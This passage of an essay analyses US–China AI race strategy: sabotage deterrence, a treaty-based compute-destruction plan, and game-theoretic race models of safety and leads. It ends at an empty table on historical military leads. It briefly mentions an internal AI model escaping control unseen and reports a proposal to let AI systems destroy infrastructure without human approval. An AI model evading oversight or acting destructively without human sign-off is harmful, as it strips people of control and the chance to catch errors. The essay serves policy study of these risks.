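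These are personal guesses, and Delaney gives reasons for doubt at each stage. Many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China could be caught off guard. It may also expect to catch up quickly and see no need for sabotage. American leaders may think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

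### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Wildeford rejects the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn those months into an enormous lead, and that no government can base its security on the hope that it won't. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, and governments come to agree with them, the follower has much less reason to sabotage the leader's AI projects.

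Many critics complain that the scheme has no clear red line. A leader could add computing power and automate its research gradually, so that its rival never saw an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs designing their successors without human help is a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold even though it is vague.

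The argument that the line is vague is stronger than the claim that it is clear, because companies hand research over to AI gradually, and people could keep nominal roles long after their work had stopped mattering. The researcher David Abecassis also objects that the final stage might last only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect it to last months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if it turned out to be shorter.

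Rivals may also misjudge how far a project has got, a problem Jason Ross Arnold raises in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model, so a state might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They want states to make their AI projects more visible to each other.

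A leader could try to escape sabotage by moving its work underground or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would slow the leader down and reveal its intentions, giving rivals grounds for stronger measures. That is a good argument about the large data centres of 2025, but it would be weaker if better algorithms allowed dangerous research with far fewer chips.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. They argue that a state whose AI programme is sabotaged ends up about where it would have been had it given the programme up, so it may as well race, because it might get away with it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces the state to spend heavily on protection and may push it towards less dangerous methods. They also doubt that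 a state would press on whatever the consequences. But if the threat mainly raises costs and causes delays, it hardly makes malfunction "assured".

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state acting on bad intelligence could attack too early and start a war. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They say the risk of escalation comes from superintelligence itself, and that limited responses that escalate in steps give both sides time to talk.

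The temptation exists even without the scheme, as the example with 100 points shows. But the scheme could still make things worse if it led governments to see sabotage as normal and to leave their data centres exposed. Delaney points out that whether the scheme is worth the risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with alignment, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

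Several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, prefer resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making American AI harder to disrupt in an attack. JPMorganChase notes that their strategy also aims to limit the harm if an adversary gains a military advantage from AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

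Resilience partly conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable. But a country can also protect its power grid, military networks and nuclear forces, which makes it harder for a rival with better AI to dominate it. This lowers q in the example and gives the country less reason to attack. Protecting its data centres may instead give a rival more reason to attack, because the rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

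### A threat built into an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed making a similar threat part of a treaty. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence to 2040, in which the United States and China ban runaway automated research and publish how they train their models.

The number of chips in the world would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, a race to superintelligence would go much faster than before. To address this, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways this could work with little bloodshed. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep running. Each country could also build its new data centres within the other's reach,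 the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that both countries agree to the threat in advance and know what would trigger it, which makes misunderstandings less likely as long as verification works. Destroying a data centre in Mongolia is also less likely to start a world war than attacking one near Washington.

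Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reason to doubt that either country would carry out the threat. It estimates that the plan would multiply the world's computing power by about 100 by 2033 and by another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. A response a few days late could therefore be useless.

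During the Cold War, fear of retaliation served its purpose by keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from using their nuclear weapons. But in Plan A, if the United States broke the agreement, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because China would then lose its own. China would also fall further behind, since in 2040 the United States would have about twice China's computing power overall but about ten times as much in the reserves that would survive an exchange of attacks.

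Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because the country that broke the agreement could quickly rebuild them. Its rival would also have to destroy that country's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

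Plan A estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but leans towards stopping the growth in computing power at first and letting software improve slowly, so that far fewer new chips would have to be destroyed if the agreement failed.

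## What one-shot race models say about a wider gap

Even if neither country attacks or sabotages the other, each must decide how careful to be while its rival works on the same technology. Game theorists study this decision with race models. In a one-shot model, each side starts with a fixed capability and chooses its level of safety once. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own choice. Solving the model for different gaps in capability shows whether a wider gap would make the leader more careful.

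### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

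A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity (e) of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − g. Overtaking therefore gives the follower a payoff of just under s − g, and letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It does better to undercut the leader if

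s − g > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > g ÷ e.

A leader that is any safer than g ÷ e will lose the race. It therefore chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. (At that point the follower gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by giving way, so it has nothing to gain.)

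| Gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. This makes it possible to translate the model into months. If dropping all precautions would save a developer 16 months, an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.5. If it would save 40 months, the same lead is a gap of only 0.2. The lead at which the leader can afford complete safety is

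lead needed = enmity × months saved by dropping all precautions.

An answer to Qian's question about the size of the lead could take this form. Any lead beyond that length adds no safety. The formula also implies that halving the time precautions take helps as much as doubling the lead. But nobody knows the two numbers on the right side of the formula, and the model's percentages depend entirely on them.

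### More competitors

The gap that matters in this model is between the two best teams, even if both are in the same country. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range, and the more teams there are, the closer the top two tend to be. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. A close domestic rival therefore cancels much of the benefit of a national lead. It cancels less if American companies would rather lose to each other than to China, because the enmity between them is then lower.

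*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more of them into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

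In one race model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. With few competitors, companies may use some of the extra resources for safety. So measures that increase the leader's computing power could improve safety or reduce it, depending on how many domestic rivals the leader has.

### When rivals know how large the gap is

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's at all. The last sounds odd, but a team can know exactly how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard powerful AI is to build. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

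| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position hesitates to cut corners, because it might cause a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make even a very capable team cut corners. But public knowledge can be safer than private if enmity is low and skill counts for little, and extra teams can reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill counts for a lot.

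The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × its lead in score)),

where this e is the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead in score wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

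Luck makes a great difference when the two states are level. Solving the equations for that case gives each state a safety level of

2 ÷ (m × enmity),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% if m is 10, 60% if m is 5 and zero if m is 2 or less. Near-parity is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, cutting corners adds too little to a state's chance of winning to be worth the risk.

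Decisiveness also determines whether openness is safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut more corners on safety if they find they are close. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their research, they pointed out that the leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which one wouldn't expect from the older model.

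They think a race becomes more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they then spent heavily to finish it faster. Frontier AI has followed fairly steady trend lines for some years, which suggests that the AI race is no longer mostly a matter of luck. It would become much more decisive if automated research could turn a small lead into a large one.

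States can also be wrong about the gap. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, a belief that Nikita Khrushchev encouraged by boasting about Soviet production. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to show how a country that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks to catch up, but it is better evidence that such beliefs cause arms build-ups than that they cause carelessness.

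If public measurements make China look closer than it is, better ones would reduce the temptation to cut corners. In a decisive race, proof that the two countries were level would increase that temptation. These models leave out war, so they also omit the danger that proof of a long lead would alarm the follower.

### A careful leader and a reckless follower

The follower's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model gets less attention than the leader's because the follower never wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the follower's safety level is (1 − enmity) times the leader's, so at full enmity the follower takes no precautions. This carelessness does no harm only because the model assumes that the better team always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

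The model by Roussel and colleagues, which gave the three ranges for evenly matched states, drops the assumption that the better team always wins. Its states can only race, with the 15% risk mentioned earlier, or pause, which carries no risk. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap makes the leader more likely to win.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
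- The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes the outcome depend less on the gap.

In the equations, a state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing is closer to developing superintelligence with full precautions than to stopping.

There are four possible outcomes. Both states may race, both may pause, or they may be in a trust dilemma, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races.

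Racing gives a state an advantage of 0.15 on the scale that measures the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that this advantage is worth six months, so a four-month lead is a gap of 0.1 and an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.2. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, the formulas give the outcomes below. The numbers in the cells are the required ratios of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely.

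| Lead | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 4 months | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 8 months | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 12 months | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. Once it is a little over five months ahead, it no longer needs to race when the follower races, unless it thinks losing control would do fairly little harm. The trust dilemma disappears at about the same point.

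The follower becomes less willing to pause as it falls behind. If the two states are level, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the follower is eight months behind, racing more than triples its chance, from 12% to 38%. It runs the 15% risk of losing control only if it wins, so a follower with poor prospects gains a lot from racing for each unit of risk it takes on. It will pause only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times when the states are level and each expects the other to pause.

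For this reason a wider gap isn't always safer, even in a model without war. Suppose both governments think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If they are level, they face a trust dilemma, in which the risk of losing control is zero if they manage a truce and 15% if they race. If one is eight months ahead, the leader pauses while the follower races, and the follower wins 38% of the time. The chance of losing control is then 0.38 × 0.15, or about 6%. The eight-month gap is therefore safer than a race between equals but more dangerous than a truce between them.

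A short lead can be worse than none. If governments consider losing control twice as bad as winning is good, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, but if one has a four-month lead, both race. The follower would no longer keep to a truce, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore the follower.

The 6% figure assumes that the loser's AI is harmless. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might continue building its own superintelligence. If that project carried a 15% risk whether or not the leader finished first, a longer lead would not reduce the danger from a reckless follower. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's AI could prevent or contain a disaster caused by the follower's.

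Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser's safety matters too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so each takes fewer. When winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, safety levels fall by half if neither state knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum. They also find that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival minds disasters less. If autocracies mind disasters less, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose, a democracy will take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

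*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a model where knowledge grows over time. It also finds that a hostile follower with a realistic chance of winning may cut corners on safety, and that in this case the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. A follower too far behind to have a realistic chance does not cut corners.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In every round, each player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. After a round in which both had played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for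 each step they were ahead.

This is weak support for the idea that the follower is reckless. The researchers looked for the effect only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe move. The opponent's last move was a better predictor, and the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher when the opponent had just made one. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone.

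### Why parity is dangerous in these models

Near-parity is most dangerous when the prize is large and a small sacrifice of safety can decide who wins it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which two evenly matched states could agree to pause, from 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of winning. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes two equal countries and likewise finds that they tend to race when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks.

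Parity can even be safe if neither side can pull ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In an illustrative case, three racing companies get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

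Gan then supposes that every company publishes its findings immediately. The companies are then always level, but they slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can win by hurrying and each bears the full risk that its own research adds. Gan notes that real open releases fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. When followers copy the leader after a few months, the race stays close, but being first is still rewarded.

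The gap affects the leader's choice only if a leader that takes precautions can still win. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a country which stops building always loses to one that continues. Whether the two could agree to stop then depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be, not on their relative positions. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make an agreement possible. A long lead therefore helps most with precautions that slow a country down, and much less with a complete halt that lasts until the follower has caught up.

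All these models also take the starting positions as given and leave out any risks the leader took to get ahead. They support having a lead when the race begins, but they don't show that a country should race to get one.

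## What models of a continuing race say about slowing down

Unlike the players in one-shot models, real rivals can watch each other and change course. The United States could slow down for three months, see whether Chinese laboratories did the same, and speed up again if they hadn't. This makes slowing down less risky, but it only helps if the rival has some reason to follow.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study whether, and under what conditions, two companies that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government making them.

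### A race against a moving threshold

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, measured so that a year of racing adds one unit. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. Pacing means developing at speed g to stay level with the threshold. If g is 0.5, a pacing company develops at half speed.

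There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a yearly rate called the hazard, which depends on the distance D between the frontier and the threshold and never falls as D grows. The chance of getting through t years without a disaster is

e^(−total hazard over the t years),

where the total adds up the hazard at each moment. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

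e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a company gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the hazard is 0.02 × D, g is 0.5, and both companies race from the threshold. After t years the frontier is 0.5t above the threshold and the hazard is 0.01t a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.005t². Over ten years the cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Over five years the chance is about 12%.

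The danger continues after a pause because existing models are still above the threshold. If the companies pause after ten years of racing, the threshold takes another ten years to catch up, and the pause adds as much hazard as the race did. The chance of disaster over the whole period is 63%, compared with 22% if they pause after five years.

### When rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing forever with a pacing strategy, in which a company's behaviour depends on its position:

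- A company that is behind races until it catches up.
- The company ahead runs to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. It may choose to wait immediately, or never.
- Companies that are level race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they are already above it, they pause until it catches up, unless it is so far behind that they prefer to race on.

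The follower's racing is harmless here, because only the frontier creates danger.

Whether companies will stick to this strategy depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant yearly hazard that would reduce a racing company's expected profits as much as the actual, changing hazard does. Let r be the rate at which companies discount future profits. For two companies level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + effective hazard). Pacing is worth at least as much if

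effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies would get from racing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05. Below that cutoff, either company can do better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does, so neither keeps pacing.

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. Above this cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't.

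The numbers in the table are only illustrations. It uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, so a year of racing raises a company's own profits by 35% and cuts its rival's by 18%. The last column assumes a discount rate of 15% and a hazard proportional to distance.

| Effective hazard | Stable strategies | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only | Below 28% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing | 28% to 89% |
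| Above 0.15 | Pacing only | Above 89% |

The companies may race even when the risk of disaster is very high, because they would lose only their future profits. The middle range is also wide, and within it the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma.

The hazard of 0.02 × D falls in this range, with an effective hazard of 0.064. Two level companies would then be willing to pause at any point in about the first twelve years of a race. After that, they would be so far past the threshold that they would rather keep racing and accept the danger.

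If the discount rate were 30% instead of 15%, the effective hazard would fall to 0.037 and only racing would be stable, because impatient companies care less about the later and more dangerous years. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, but when hazard is proportional to distance, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

One company can't bring about joint pacing by itself. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a company with a small lead slows down at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected profits are 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

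Companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one starts racing. This works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every level of capability still to come, and if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The threat is believable under that limit because racing is a stable response to racing.

More elaborate threats and promises can't always sustain pacing. If the hazard is low and companies discount the future heavily enough, two companies that start level at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date. A company can guarantee itself a minimum profit by pausing, because its rival doesn't want a disaster either. Too high a chance of disaster would leave the companies with less than that minimum. But the ceiling applies only if r is larger than α and g is above one half,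 so it doesn't cover the example in the table.

### A longer lead can make the leader less willing to wait

In the one-shot models, a company far enough ahead can take precautions and still win. A continuing race has no finish line, and a leader that waits lets the follower catch up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under the pacing strategy, a longer lead can turn a leader that would have waited into one that keeps racing, but never the reverse. A leader with a long lead has more to give up, and it has to wait longer before its rival catches up and starts to hold back too.

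With the values from the table and a hazard of 0.02 × D, an eight-month lead is just short enough for the leader to wait for the follower. A leader at the threshold would race for about 22 months and then pause. The follower would catch up eight months later, both would wait about another 14 months for the threshold to catch up, and they would then pace together. The chance of disaster along the way is about 3%. If the lead were longer than about nine months, the leader would never wait.

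The nine-month figure depends entirely on made-up inputs. The direction of the effect is more important, and it counts against the plan to build a long lead first and slow down later. If AI is a continuing contest, as Anthropic believes, a government that intends to use up its lead by slowing down would be better off committing to this before the lead grows. The exception is when the danger is so high that it exceeds the higher cutoff. A leader at the threshold then starts pacing immediately, however far ahead it is.

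### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each company has known exactly how capable its rival is. In an extension of the model, a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a new system, after a fixed lag. A company that secretly races during the lag gets ahead by

lag × (1 − g)

before its rival can respond. With g at 0.5, an eight-month lag gives it a four-month lead, which it keeps even if the rival then races too. The longer the lag, the harder it is to sustain pacing.

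How much the lag matters depends on the danger. We can assume the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold and take the other values from the table.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 12 months |
| 8% | About 3 years |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |

If the hazard is 15% or more, pacing continues however long the lag is. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. On these numbers, a lag of that length would matter only if the hazard were barely above 5%.

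That is probably too reassuring, because the extension assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. A model that does AI research inside a company could create both before then. It could speed up the development of its successors, so that a secret racer gained much more than half the lag, and it could escape control before outsiders knew it existed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluation group such as METR work inside them.

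Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied companies that can never restart once they stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the profit even for a company whose rival has stopped. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. In their numerical example, though, this happens only if the average delay is at least fifteen times the average time to disaster, so delay alone is a weak obstacle to stopping.

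Distrust is a stronger obstacle to stopping. If each company suspects strongly enough that the other will never stop, whatever happens, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. With somewhat more trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. Faster news about the other company can then do harm, because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worth the risk only when news is faster still.

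These results don't directly apply to a slowdown that a country can reverse. Fudenberg and Koh note that when companies can restart, the threat of restarting could lead them to stop earlier or race longer than they would if stopping were permanent.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, is much bleaker. It argues that making the possible catastrophe worse does nothing to discourage a race to AGI.

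Two rivals are ready to deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, p the chance that the AGI is safe, and C the cost of a catastrophe to each side. The payoffs are

deploying first: pV − (1 − p)C − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)C.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I.

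If p is 0.8, I is 1 and C is 100, each side will deploy for any prize worth more than 1.25. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because both sides rush to deploy there even though they expect to end up worse off than if neither did. If C rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 251.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25.

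The result is even worse if each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a side gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then prevents a riskier deployment, which is worth 0.1 × C, or 10 points when C is 100. That side would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a larger C makes it more eager. A serious accident that convinced both sides of the danger could therefore speed up the race.

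Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. Several assumptions differ.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What each side chooses | Whether to make a single, irreversible deployment | A speed, which it can change at any time |
| Prize | The winner takes all | Both keep earning |
| If one side holds back | The rival deploys anyway, and the danger is the same | The frontier may slow down, and the rival may then slow down too |

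The disagreement comes mainly from what happens when one side holds back. Tan takes it as given that the rival will deploy, so waiting changes who wins but not how dangerous the outcome is. Now suppose there is a chance q that the rival would also hold back, leaving both sides with nothing gained or lost. Deploying first is then better only if

pV − I > q(1 − p)C,

and the catastrophe is back in the calculation. With q at just 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 3.75 if C is 100, and more than 26.25 if C is 1,000. The cancellation therefore needs near certainty that the rival will go ahead, as well as equal danger whoever deploys. It describes a scramble in the last days before deployment better than it describes years of development.

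Tan is closer to those who advocate a long lead. If monitoring confirms that the follower can't deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the race and wait until deploying is worth the risk. Near the end of the race, however, the follower could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

To prevent this, Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example with C at 100, a share of about 49% would be enough to make both sides wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. This raises the commitment problem again, because the promise would have to bind a winner that had just become dominant.

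### Followers that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* covers a follower that might deploy something dangerous before it catches up, which the previous two models cover little. Its players are states from the start. They learn about a technology in three steps and can use it safely at the last. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second step, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

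A follower at the first step has only a crude version of the technology, which it barely understands. At the second step, it can get the same performance with less risk. Catching up therefore makes a follower safer if it would have taken the greater risk anyway, but it makes the race more dangerous if the follower would otherwise have waited.

Which case applies depends on enmity (how bad it is to lose, compared with a disaster) multiplied by how likely the crude version is to settle the contest. Suppose the better-understood version carries a 1% risk of disaster each time a state tries it. If the product is 2% or less, both states can wait until the technology is safe. Somewhat above that, the follower waits while it is behind but deploys once it has caught up, so a tie is riskier than a gap. If the product is higher still, the follower gambles while it is behind, and the gap is riskier.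 The leader may then take more risks of its own, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. (The pattern holds for some ranges of the other inputs, not all.)

How dangerous the follower is therefore depends on more than how many months behind it is. An eight-month gap might discourage China if only the very best AI could decide the contest, but might tempt it to gamble if slightly weaker AI would be enough.

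Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, if the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it before it is safe. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Reducing that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard also favours pacing.

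*Safety Not Guaranteed* warns other countries against treating these results as a general reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. Lower enmity never increases the danger in the model, and building trust may work better than helping one side.

### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and they say only that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. Some differences between companies and countries would make pacing easier for countries. For example, a government that cares about its citizens' lives would lose more than future profits in a disaster, so it should be willing to slow down at lower levels of danger.

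If rivalry is so strong that states care mainly about their relative position, β is almost as large as α, and they gain almost nothing by racing together. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.29, the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so pacing becomes stable at much lower levels of danger. But the higher cutoff doesn't change, so mutual racing remains stable up to the same level of danger as before. Stronger rivalry also makes a secret lead more valuable.

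Other differences make the results less applicable to countries. The model leaves out war, sabotage and theft, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Both sides also have the same top speed, whereas American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones.

The model's most important simplification may be that safety progresses at a fixed rate. Advocates of a long lead want to move people and computing power into safety work during a pause. If that made the threshold rise faster, the leader would have more reason to wait than in the model. If safety researchers instead need ever stronger AI models to make progress, the threshold would rise more slowly during a pause, and the leader would have less reason to wait.

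## What leading countries and companies have done with their leads

The case for a long lead assumes that the leader will use part of it to work on safety. Race models can show when that would be in a leader's interest, but finding out whether leaders do it requires looking at what they have done with their leads. In the twentieth century the United States led Germany and then the Soviet Union in several dangerous technologies, and American AI companies have led Chinese ones for as long as anyone has measured the gap.

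### Four military leads

| Case | Gap as it was | Gap as the leader saw it | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
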